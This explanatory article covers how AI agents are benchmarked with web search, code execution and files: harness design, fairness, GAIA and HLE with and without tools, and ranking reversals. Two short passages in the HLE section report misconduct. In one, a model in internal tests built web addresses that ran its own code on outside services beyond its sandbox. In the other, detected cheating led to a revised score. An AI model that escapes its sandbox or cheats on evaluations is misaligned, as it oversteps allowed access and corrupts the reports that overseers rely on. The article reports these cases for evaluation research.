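# Testing AI Agents with Web Search, Code Execution and Files: What the Scores Measure

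## What is a tool-equipped sandbox test?

A tool-equipped sandbox test is a benchmark in which a language model works on each task inside an isolated computer before answering. The model can run programs and open files there, and in many such tests it can also search the web and look at images. In the older, tool-free kind of benchmark, the model answers from its own knowledge and reasoning, as in a closed-book exam. Tests with tools now account for much of how people compare AI models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, combines nine evaluations into a single Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 60% of the index's weight to the five evaluations in which a model acts through tools over many turns.

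### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet or load a web page. For that it needs a program around it, the harness, which turns some of the model's text into actions. (Many papers call this program a scaffold.) One task then runs roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the model the task, some general instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model may call, such as a web search, and the list gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs.
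2. The model replies. To act, it writes a tool call into the reply: the name of a tool and the inputs for it, in a fixed format that the harness can recognise.
3. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation. The result may be a page of text, a picture or an error message.
4. The model reads the conversation again, now one result longer, and replies again.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model submits its work or reaches a limit.

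A model running in this loop is called an agent. A turn is one reply together with its tool calls, and a trajectory is the full record of turns and results on one task. In the simplest version of the loop, called ReAct, a single model alternates between reasoning and acting. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares two more elaborate designs against ReAct as the baseline.

The loop makes a test result harder to interpret. On a tool-free question the model gives one reply, which is right or wrong, but an agent may make fifty decisions on one task, each starting from the state the earlier ones left. If it overwrites a source file at turn 6, the original is still gone at turn 40. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, likewise explains that agents change their surroundings and adapt to intermediate results, which makes them useful but also hard to evaluate.

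### What goes into a score

The model is the trained network plus settings such as how long it may reason before replying. Whoever runs the test supplies everything else in the loop.

Besides passing messages back and forth, the harness manages the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A long task can fill that window, and harnesses handle this differently. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Artificial Analysis uses a harness called mini-swe-agent that never shortens the conversation, so the agent always sees its full transcript. In the company's own harness, Stirrup, the agent writes a summary of its progress when the window is 70% full, and the harness then clears the earlier turns. If the agent leaves a detail out of its summary, it has to find it again. Such choices can affect scores considerably. Starace found gaps of up to 28 percentage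 points between harnesses for one model.

Tools with the same name can also differ. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers a web search tool. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, it can use either the search service the developer built into the model or an outside service that works with any model. If the tester doesn't name an outside service, the tool defaults to the built-in one, so an OpenAI model searches through OpenAI and a Claude model through Anthropic, although a results table might record "web search: yes" for both.

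The sandbox is the isolated computer, usually a container, which behaves like a small separate machine. It protects the tester's own systems from whatever code the model writes, and it gives the agent a place to keep files between turns. The tester can also install programs there that make a task easier, such as text-recognition software for an agent that needs to read a scanned contract. Some model developers also run code for the model on their own servers. Inspect supports this, but each execution starts fresh, without files from earlier calls, so UK AISI recommends it more for help with a calculation than for long tasks.

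The budget is the set of all limits on the run, whether on turns, time per command, total time, tokens (the small units of text by which providers count and bill usage) or money. UK AISI's documentation includes an example for hacking puzzles that allows 30 messages in total and three minutes per command. Artificial Analysis allows 500 turns in one of its tests and 100 in another.

If the agent can go online, the web becomes part of the test. Pages change and disappear, search engines reorder their results, and sites block automated visitors. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses GAIA, a question set that requires browsing, as a test case because randomness in live search results and chains of reasoning can make the same agent right on one run and wrong on the next. A tester can fix the harness, the tools, the sandbox and the budget, but can't keep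 the live web the same between a run in March and a run in November.

One company's tests already show how widely the conditions vary.

| Test | What the model may use | Web access | Turn limit | What it hands in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond (1,000 hard academic questions) | Nothing | None | One reply | A short answer |
| AA-AnalystAgent (80 data-analysis questions) | Code, image viewer | Can fetch pages, has no search tool | 100 | A number or label |
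| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (91 tasks from long office projects) | Command line, image viewer | None | 500 | Finished files |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (220 professional tasks) | Command line, image viewer | Search and page fetching | 250 | Finished files |

In all three tests with tools, only models that can process images get the image viewer.

### One test taken apart: GDPval-AA v2.1

GDPval is a set of work tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis' way of running it, currently at version 2.1. It counted towards the Intelligence Index until version 5.0 of the index and is now reported separately. It is a good example because it uses nearly every kind of tool at once, and because Artificial Analysis publishes the details down to the version numbers of the installed software.

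Every model runs in Stirrup. Artificial Analysis' *Stirrup* (2025), the launch announcement, describes a light framework that lets the model decide how to tackle a task, while other frameworks impose a fixed pattern of steps. The company borrowed practices for handling context and designing tools from existing agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so even this light framework reflects a view of how an agent should work.

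The model gets up to six tools:

- Web search sends a query to the Brave search engine and returns the top five results, each with a title, an address and a short description.
- Web fetch loads one page and returns its main content as plain formatted text.
- The command line runs commands in the sandbox and returns their output, any error messages and a code that shows whether the command succeeded.
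- The image viewer opens a picture from the sandbox, shrunk to at most one megapixel. Models without vision do not get this tool.
- Finish ends the task. The agent writes a short summary and lists the exact location of every file it wants to submit.
- Abandon also ends the task, with a reason and no files, for an agent that concludes the work is impossible.

Each task starts in a fresh sandbox that already holds the reference files, so nothing carries over from an earlier task. The sandbox runs Linux and has several hundred packages installed, including LibreOffice for office documents, Tesseract for reading text in images, a browser, and the usual Python libraries for data, charts and spreadsheets. The harness stops any command after ten minutes. Files persist between commands, but each command starts in the default folder, even if the agent moved to another folder in the previous one. Artificial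 Analysis warns about this in the prompt because an agent that forgets it will work in the wrong folder without noticing. As the 250-turn limit approaches, the harness sends the agent the number of turns remaining.

In an invented example, the office manager of a small charity wants a spreadsheet of last quarter's mileage payments and a one-page memo for the treasurer. The sandbox contains three reference files: a list of 140 car trips, a Word document with the travel policy, and a photograph of a crumpled parking receipt.

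The agent begins on the command line, where it lists the files and prints the first rows of the trip list. It then extracts the text of the policy, which entitles staff to the official government rate on the day of travel. None of the files contains that rate, so the agent searches for it. The first of the five results is an accountant's blog and the third is the tax authority's page. The descriptions are too short to determine the rate, so the agent fetches the tax authority's page and learns that the rate changed mid-quarter.

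The agent then opens the photograph of the receipt and, if its model has vision, reads 12.40. Without vision, it can run Tesseract on the photograph, but because the receipt is crumpled, Tesseract may well return 72.40 or nothing usable. The agent writes a short program to calculate the payments, which crashes because somebody typed eleven of the dates as text. It reads the error message, repairs the dates and reruns the program. It drafts the memo, converts it to PDF and then to an image, looks at the image, and finds that the last column of the table has run off the page. It fixes this and calls the finish tool with the locations of both files. One trip had no distance recorded, and since the agent cannot ask the office manager, it states its assumption in the summary.

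That run went well and took perhaps fifteen turns, but its success depended on several things that had little to do with how well the model reasons. If Brave's five results had not included the tax authority, the agent might have used last year's rate from the blog. The receipt was easy or hard to read depending on whether the harness included an image viewer. The agent also has to submit its work through the finish tool, and it fails the task if it does not, even if the work was careful.

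Work like this has no answer key, so Artificial Analysis compares submissions in pairs. A language model, drawn from a panel of three by different developers, receives the task, the reference files and two anonymous submissions, and judges which one responds better to the task. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into ratings. Its basic form, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each contestant a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. The version used here, Crowd-BT, also accounts for some judges being more reliable than others. Artificial Analysis reports the results as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600.

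A rating on that scale ranks a model against others that ran in the same harness, based on those judges' opinions. It doesn't measure how many tasks the model completed. In the mileage example, the judge would have the travel policy but not the official rate, which was only on the web, so a neat spreadsheet built on last year's rate could win.

### From question sets to GAIA

In the early 2020s the best-known benchmarks were large tool-free question sets. One of them, MMLU, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, close to the estimated 89.8% for human experts. The common response was to write harder questions. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) instead uses questions that an ordinary person finds simple but tedious, and that a model cannot answer in one go.

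Some benchmarks before GAIA gave the model a fixed set of functions to call, or a closed artificial environment. Mialon and colleagues objected that such tests risk measuring how well a system has learned those particular functions. GAIA prescribes no tools. It has 466 questions, some with an attached file, and a system may try to answer them by any method.

Level 1 questions require at most one tool and usually no more than five steps, Level 2 questions require roughly five to ten steps and a mix of tools, and Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools. These boundaries are loose. One Level 1 question asks how many patients enrolled in an acne trial, as listed on a US government website, and the annotator who wrote the solution needed eight steps, all in a web browser. One Level 3 question starts from a photograph on NASA's picture-of-the-day page. The solver has to recognise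 the astronaut who appears smaller in it, identify that person's astronaut group, and give the name of the group member who spent the least time in space, along with the number of minutes ("White; 5876").

Every answer is a number, a few words or a short list, so a program can grade it by comparing it with the reference answer, allowing for small differences in format. This makes scoring easy and leaves little room for dispute. Because the program checks only the final answer, an agent that reaches 5876 through a lucky mistake gets full credit.

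To check that each question had exactly one right answer, two further annotators answered each draft independently. Of 623 drafts, 68% passed as they stood, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. The instructions required answers that did not appear in plain text anywhere online and would not change over time, which is why many questions name a date or a particular version of a Wikipedia page. Mialon and colleagues still expected the benchmark to decay as pages vanished or answers leaked into training data.

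The November 2023 scores are out of date, but they show how systems performed on the benchmark at the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by level, with the best recent entry from the official leaderboard in the last row.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| AutoGPT, an early agent program, running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
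| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by hand | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| Human annotators | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Top leaderboard entry, June 2026 | 97.85 | 91.82 | 87.76 |

Tools helped GPT-4 a great deal at Level 1, but the results depended on who chose them. AutoGPT let the model pick its own tools, and at Level 2 it did worse than GPT-4 with no tools. For the plugin scores, people typed each question into ChatGPT and selected the plugins that seemed most useful for it. Mialon and colleagues called these scores an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might reach if the right tools were always chosen for it. They could not reproduce the scores exactly because plugins kept changing or disappearing. In one example, GPT-4 worked out the colours of a parachute in the film *Goldfinger* by refining its own search, but the team could not reproduce this after OpenAI replaced the browsing plugin.

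GPT-4 without tools scored above zero even on GAIA questions that the annotators had solved by browsing, mostly because it had memorised facts they had looked up. A GAIA score therefore reflects both a model's ability to find information and what it has memorised.

Systems have since closed the gap with people. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models with two harnesses on GAIA's 165 public questions, and the best combination scored 64.8%. The official *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a June 2026 entry with 93.36% on the questions whose answers remain private, compared with 92% for the human annotators. Those two scores come from slightly different sets of questions, so the one-point difference means little. The maintainers have closed the leaderboard for the public questions as "no longer informative".

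The June 2026 entry combines four models, so its 93% is not the score of any one of them. Two of the four, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. Princeton HAL's *GAIA Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 62.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 below 29% in the Princeton runs. The question sets differ, and the other two models contributed something, but a rise of that size is hard to explain unless much of it came from the system around the models.

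GAIA is nearly exhausted as a test, and its successor, Gaia2, changes the environment as well as the questions. According to Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard*, the environment keeps changing while the agent works. Instructions can be ambiguous, new events arrive partway through a task, and an agent that takes too long to reason can miss its chance to act.

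## What does "fair" mean for a test with tools?

People who call a test with tools fairer than one without them can mean different things. Some mean that the test resembles the work the model will do in actual use. Others mean that every model is tested under the same conditions, so that a difference in scores comes from a difference in ability. Still others mean that the model works under the same rules as the people whose scores are reported beside its own. A test can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

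GAIA's first results had this problem. At Level 1, human annotators scored 85 percentage points higher than GPT-4, but the annotators had a web browser and GPT-4 had no tools. The USA Mathematical Olympiad, a two-day proof contest for high-school students, allows a comparison that is closer to even. Contestants work with pencil and paper, and Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview no tools for the 2026 problems. The model scored 97.6%, according to its system card of April 2026, the company's report on the model's abilities and risks. That score is less good for predicting how useful the model would be to a working mathematician, who has a computer and a library.

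AA-Briefcase, the test built from long office projects, gives up some realism to compare models fairly. Its tasks follow one another over several simulated weeks, and in a real office a bad analysis in week one would spoil the report in week three. Artificial Analysis instead starts every task afresh and, where a later task depends on earlier work, can give all models the same reference version of that work. If each model carried its own mistakes forward, one early error would count several times, and by week three the models would no longer be doing the same task. This design means the test can't measure how well a model handles its own earlier mistakes, which matters a great deal on a long project.

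Equal conditions for all models can also mean different things. Artificial Analysis says it tests all models under identical conditions, but it sets the randomness of the output to 0 for models that do not reason before replying and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another setting. It also lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows. "Identical" here means that the same rules apply to every model, and those rules allow settings suited to each one. Some testers apply the same idea to the harness and run each model in its own.

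### Does the tool remove an obstacle or do the work?

Educational testing had words for this problem long before language models. The construct is the ability that a tester wants to measure. Construct-irrelevant variance is the part of the differences between scores that comes from anything else, apart from chance. In the simplest model, a score X is the sum of the construct C, irrelevant influences I and random error E. If the three are independent of each other, their variances add up:

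Var(X) = Var(C) + Var(I) + Var(E)

An obstacle that lowers every model's score by five points doesn't add to Var(I) or change the ranking. It still distorts a comparison with people who didn't face it. An obstacle or tool distorts the ranking when it affects some models more than others.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) described two problems that can distort test scores, irrelevant difficulty and irrelevant easiness. A history exam written in dense prose creates irrelevant difficulty for a weak reader, who may know the history and still lose marks. Irrelevant easiness arises when a question's wording gives the answer away to somebody who doesn't know the subject. A tool can reduce the difficulty or introduce the easiness, depending on the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure.

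Calculators are the best-known case. A calculator does the work being tested in a long-division test, but in a test of whether a pupil can set up a compound-interest problem, it prevents a slip in multiplication from hiding sound reasoning. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, compared students who took SAT-type questions with and without a calculator. Scores rose modestly overall, but calculators helped on some questions and hurt on others. A student who uses one may well miss the shortcut that a question rewards. For several years the SAT allowed calculators in only one of its two maths sections, and the digital version now allows them throughout.

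The question with open-book exams is whether to test memory. A doctor who can look up a dose in practice loses little by forgetting it, so making a prescribing test closed-book adds irrelevant difficulty. But recall is part of the job in an emergency, when there is no time to consult a manual. Durning and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations*, reviewed the research and found too little evidence to justify using only one of the two formats, so they suggested combining them.

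The same reasoning applies to models, and tools can change their scores a lot. Chartography, by the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on unusual charts such as wind roses and candlestick charts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model scored 42.6% when it could only look at the chart, and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code in a container. The tools remove an obstacle for someone who only needs the right number from a chart, but they are a problem for someone studying visual perception, because a program that measures pixels has replaced the model's perception.

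Allowing tools also changes the gap between the models' scores. On these charts, Fable 5.1 led Claude Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by about 3 with them. Much of the 13-point gap seems to have come from a skill that the tools could replace.

### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

Many developers publish two scores on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), one with tools and one without, which makes it useful for seeing how tools affect a comparison. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues collected 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to the humanities. The answers are short or multiple-choice, so a grader can check them easily, and the questions are meant to be hard to answer with a quick internet search. The version in the journal *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026),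 calls HLE a "closed-ended academic benchmark". This term describes the form of the questions and doesn't specify whether a model may use tools.

Testers have decided for themselves what is fair, and their answers differ. Scale AI's official leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam leaves tools out. Zoom, the video-call company, created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because it objected to that exclusion and thought existing leaderboards had left people confused about which system was best.

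In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and code execution, with a blocklist for sites known to discuss the exam. The table compares these results with those of other models that have both scores. The first four rows come from the Mythos Preview card and the next three from the Fable 5.1 card. The DeepSeek figures are the developer's own, taken from *HLE With Tools* on LLM Reference, a site that tracks published scores.

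| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
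| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 37.8 | 51.5 | 13.7 |

The order does change among the four models on the April card. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is second without tools and last with them. This is a ranking reversal, in which one model beats another under one setup and loses to it under a different one. With 2,500 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so Gemini's last place, 0.7 points behind GPT-5.4, means little. It is harder to explain by chance how Gemini lost a lead of more than four points over both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

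It may still have little to do with Gemini itself. Anthropic took its rivals' figures from their own reports or from public leaderboards, so each company chose its own tools, budget and grader. The three models in the September card give a cleaner comparison because Anthropic made and tested all of them. Their order stays the same, but the gap between first and third shrinks from 4.3 points to 1.4.

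The gap shrinks partly because a model that fails more questions has more room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain it. Tools gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a net gain equal to 30% of the questions it had missed without them, compared with about 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models started less than two points apart. Either DeepSeek's model uses tools much better or DeepSeek gave it better ones, and DeepSeek's published table does not describe the tools.

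Such poor description is common. LLM Reference lists no harness for 11 of the 16 entries in its with-tools ranking. The setups that are documented differ. Meta gave its Muse Spark 1.1 a command line and a browser and had OpenAI's o3-mini grade the answers, while Anthropic had its own Claude Opus 4.6 grade Fable 5.1. One entry, at 54.6%, is Google's Deep Research Max, a finished research product rather than a bare model.

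Even scores from the same company may not be comparable. Mythos Preview's with-tools run in April allowed up to three million tokens per question, with regular compaction of the conversation to make room. In September, Fable 5.1 had a limit of one million tokens and no compaction. Its fetch tool was also restricted to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic added that restriction after internal tests in which a model could build web addresses that ran its own code on outside services, beyond the sandbox. Because of these differences, Mythos Preview's 64.7% and Fable 5.1's 65.0% don't prove that the newer model is hardly better with tools.

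In February, Anthropic (2026) also revised the with-tools score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 53.1% to 53.0% after a better detector found three more cases of cheating. Tool-free scores never need this kind of correction, though the change here was tiny.

Launch material for the newest models often omits scores without tools. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists only with-tools scores for HLE: 74.2% for Fable 5.2, 67.7% for Opus 5.5 and 57.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For Chartography, it lists only scores without tools, with Fable 5.2 at 73.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 71.0%. Fable leads GPT-6 Astra by 17 points on HLE and by about 2 on Chartography, but readers of the page can't tell how much of the difference between those leads comes from the subject matter and how much from the tools.

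### Why a bundle hides the cause

Mythos Preview scored 7.9 points higher with search, fetching, code execution, programmatic tool calling and compaction. Programmatic tool calling lets the model write a program that uses the other tools, and compaction let it keep working for longer. Because one run had all of these and the other had none, we can't tell how much each contributed to the gain.

To separate just search from code, a tester needs four runs: neither tool, search only, code only, and both. Write N, S, C and B for the four scores. Search alone adds S − N, code alone adds C − N, and whatever remains is the interaction between them:

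interaction = B − S − C + N

Anthropic's card reports N = 56.8 and B = 64.7. Suppose search alone would have given 63 and code alone 59. Search is then worth 6.2 points, code is worth 2.2, and the interaction is −0.5, because the model can answer some questions with either tool and each question counts only once. If search alone would instead have given 57 and code alone 64, search is worth 0.2 points, code is worth 7.2, and the interaction is +0.5. Both invented cases fit the published scores, but they would lead to opposite advice for a company that has to keep its agents offline.

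Some of the gain might also have come from the extra working room, since compaction and a limit of three million tokens let a model work on a problem through many rounds. A control run with the same number of tokens but no search or code would test this. The net gain also doesn't show how many answers changed. On 2,500 questions, 7.9 points is about 198 more correct answers. The tools may have corrected 198 answers and made none wrong, or corrected 260 and made 62 wrong, perhaps because a confidently worded web page led the model to abandon a correct answer.

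Whether a tool is fair on HLE depends on the question, because the same tool can replace the skill being tested on one question and not on the next. On a question about the wording of an obscure inscription, search supplies the knowledge being tested, while code doesn't help. A question that asks how many ways there are to colour a shape, up to rotation, is probably meant to test an argument from symmetry, but a ten-line program can count the cases instead. On a physics question that ends in an ugly integral, the program only spares the model some arithmetic.

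HLE-Diamond, the refined 1,000-question version of HLE, is split into 500 questions that mostly require reasoning and 500 that mostly require knowledge. Testing each tool separately on each half would be far more informative than reporting one combined score.

### An index that uses both kinds of test

Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond without tools, as one part of a mixed index. Version 5.0.1 consists of these tests:

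| Test | Weight | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | Produces files for long office projects, in an offline sandbox |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes real open-source software |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | Carries out research workflows on a command line |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Carries out technical tasks on a command line |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Works across simulated business apps |
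| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Answers factual questions or admits that it does not know |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers academic questions without tools |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Solves research-level physics problems |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions about long documents without tools |

Most of these tests need tools because of what they measure. A test of command-line work, for example, requires a command line. AA-Omniscience should exclude web search because it measures which facts a model can recall and whether it acknowledges when it can't answer. A search engine would supply the facts and leave the model with far fewer gaps to acknowledge.

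Mixing the two kinds of test keeps the index from depending entirely on either, much as Durning and colleagues recommended for exams. The drawback is that one number now covers two constructs. If the tool-equipped tests carry 60% of the weight, a model that scores 5 points higher than its rival on all of them and 7.5 points lower on everything else will tie with it, and a reader who sees only the total won't know that the two are good at different things.

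Of HLE-Diamond's 1,000 questions, 272 include an image. A model that can't process images gets only the text of those questions, but Artificial Analysis still grades it on all 1,000. If such a model answered 60% of the text questions correctly and none of the image questions, it would score about 44%. Whether that's fair depends again on what the test is meant to measure. Someone choosing an assistant should know that it can't process images, but for someone asking how well a model reasons about chemistry, the image questions add irrelevant difficulty.

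The less obvious case is GDP.pdf, a set of 100 professional tasks based on 4,592 pages of PDF documents. People who do such tasks at work would certainly have tools. Surge AI, which made the test, sends each PDF through the model developer's own document feature, the part of a paid service that accepts a file and prepares it for the model. Artificial Analysis refuses to use that feature because outsiders can't see what happens inside it and because it sits in a layer above the model. If the feature is used, a difference in scores could reflect how one company's product handles PDFs, or which company hosts the model.

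Artificial Analysis extracts the text, including text recognised from scanned pages, and sends all of it to every model. Models that accept images also get pictures of the pages. Each model then answers in one reply, without browsing or running code.

This is a sensible way to compare models, though providers' decisions can still affect the results. Some services limit how many images a request may contain. For those, Artificial Analysis combines two to four pages into one image. If there are still too many images, it includes only the first part of the document. It also lowers the resolution where space is short. A model may therefore get a worse view of a small table than its rival because its service has stricter limits.

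### Testing a model or testing a product

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) traces a good deal of confusion in agent testing to two groups of readers with different needs. In the paper's terms, model evaluation tells researchers what a model can do and whether a new method improves it. Downstream evaluation helps buyers and builders choose a complete system for a job, so its results include the dollar cost of a run as well as the accuracy. A test built for researchers can therefore mislead a buyer even if it contains no errors.

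Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels. A model can answer them with the entire novel in its context window, or with only a few relevant passages retrieved from it. NovelQA sends the model all of its questions about a novel in one batch, which spreads the cost of reading the book over many answers. Users tend to ask one question at a time, so with the first method they would pay for the whole novel with each question. Kapoor and colleagues found the two methods about equally accurate, but retrieval was far cheaper when questions came one at a time. NovelQA therefore made the first method look like better value than it would be for a customer.

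HLE scores need sorting in the same way. Mythos Preview's 56.8% is a model evaluation, and so is its 64.7% if the rival model had the same tools. The 54.6% for Deep Research Max is useful to somebody considering buying that product, but it is a poor measure of the underlying model because it also depends on Google's choice of search service and instructions.

The two versions of GDP.pdf differ in the same way. Surge AI's version includes the provider's document feature, so it is more useful to a law firm that is buying that feature to upload its contracts. A researcher asking which model reads better learns more from Artificial Analysis's version. The difference between the two scores doesn't show how much the document feature helps, because the two companies also use different models as judges.

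## What do code execution, files and image tools add to a score?

A tester can measure how much a computer adds to a model's score by giving the model the same questions with and without the computer, and keeping the computer as plain as possible. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models this way in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*. They call the setup LLM-in-Sandbox.

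The sandbox is a Linux container with Python, a few scientific libraries and an internet connection. The model has a command line, a file editor and a function that ends the task. It can take up to 100 turns and install any software, and it must write its answer to a file. In the other condition, it reads the question and writes a single reply.

All six subjects are outside programming. The mathematics test uses the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, with 16 attempts at each. Physics has 650 undergraduate problems, chemistry has 450 multiple-choice questions, and biomedicine has 500 hard medical questions. The long-document test has 100 questions, each asked four times, about sets of documents that run to roughly 100,000 tokens. Instruction following has 300 requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a required sentence length. The table shows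 the percentage of correct answers without and with the sandbox.

| Model | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics | Long documents | Biomedicine | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.6 → 92.2 | 83.3 → 84.4 | 46.7 → 52.5 | 60.5 → 61.8 | 37.0 → 38.0 | 59.3 → 72.0 |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 → 97.9 | 81.1 → 81.6 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 66.3 → 66.8 | 55.8 → 49.0 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 → 97.7 | 76.7 → 77.8 | 37.6 → 45.2 | 60.8 → 63.8 | 38.8 → 41.6 | 60.3 → 74.7 |
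| MiniMax-M2 | 71.3 → 76.3 | 54.0 → 68.4 | 30.3 → 35.8 | 52.3 → 58.5 | 26.2 → 28.2 | 73.0 → 61.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 90.2 → 94.4 | 74.4 → 77.6 | 40.6 → 42.3 | 60.3 → 61.8 | 40.4 → 35.4 | 65.0 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 → 41.5 | 48.7 → 54.0 | 23.9 → 28.9 | 24.6 → 23.9 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 34.7 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 → 32.5 | 56.4 → 49.3 | 22.9 → 25.6 | 8.6 → 10.5 | 10.2 → 9.4 | 33.7 → 29.0 |

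The score rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons, and physics was the only subject in which every model improved. The largest gain and the largest loss were both in mathematics, where Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, rose by 15.5 points and the much smaller Qwen3-4B fell by 13.5. MiniMax-M2 gained 14.4 points in chemistry but lost 11.7 in instruction following, which moved it from first to fifth among the seven models. These models all date from 2025 and newer ones score higher, but few later experiments cover as many subjects with the same plain sandbox.

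Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit consistently from the sandbox, but they define a strong model as one that does better with it than without it, so the conclusion is partly true by definition. Qwen3-Coder counts as strong, although its mathematics score without tools was the lowest of the seven models.

The two conditions also differ in their instructions. With the sandbox, the model must write and run code, and it may not write an answer such as "A" directly into a program. These rules suit a contest problem but are odd for a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis, which usually requires no computation. This may help explain why GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine and Kimi-K2 lost 5.0. A run with the sandbox and milder instructions could settle the question. Keeping the instructions and removing the sandbox would not work, because the model would have no way to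 run the code they require.

The models also used different numbers of tokens with and without the sandbox. Qwen3-Coder used about 2,500 tokens per mathematics problem without it and 10,400 with it, so some of its 15.5-point gain may come from working for longer. That can't explain Kimi-K2's gain, because its token use fell from 25,700 to 14,900.

### Tool gain and the order of the models

The tool gain of a model is its score with tools minus its score without them. If N is the score without tools and T the score with them, then for a model A

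G(A) = T(A) − N(A)

Suppose A leads B without tools. B overtakes A once tools are available if its extra gain is larger than the lead it has to make up:

G(B) − G(A) > N(A) − N(B)

The mathematics results contain two such reversals. The last column below gives the share of previously wrong answers that the sandbox recovered, on balance.

| Model | Without sandbox | With sandbox | Tool gain | Share recovered |
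|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 90.2 | 94.4 | +4.2 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.8 | 97.7 | +7.9 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 87.8 | 97.9 | +10.1 | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 32.5 | −13.5 | none |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 26.0 | 41.5 | +15.5 | 21% |

When given a computer, the top three models in mathematics finish in the reverse of their tool-free order. GPT-5 scores 2.4 points below Kimi-K2 without tools, but it gains 5.9 points more from the computer and finishes 3.5 points ahead. Someone who chose the model with the best tool-free mathematics score would get the one that ranks third when all of them have a computer.

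Ceiling effects make these gains hard to compare. Kimi-K2 could have gained at most 9.8 points, while Qwen3-Coder could have gained 74. Qwen3-Coder gained the most points, but GPT-5 recovered four times as large a share of the points it had missed without tools. Shares are also hard to compare, because the last few problems a good model misses are probably harder than those a weak model misses. Cheng and colleagues propose the tool gain as a measure of how well a model can use a computer. But a model can increase its tool gain by scoring lower without tools, so the gain should be reported with the two scores it comes from.

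Sampling error is the other difficulty. With 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points. With the sandbox, GPT-5 beat DeepSeek by one correct answer out of 480 and Kimi-K2 by 17, about as many as a model gets for solving one problem on all 16 attempts. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck in individual runs. Across repeats of the experiment on the same 30 problems, the 5.9-point difference between the gains of GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 would have a standard error of about 2.4 points at most, so it is probably real for these problems. But repeated attempts don't measure how the models would do on 30 other problems, and one or two problems that happen to be easy to solve with code could account for most of the change at the top of the ranking.

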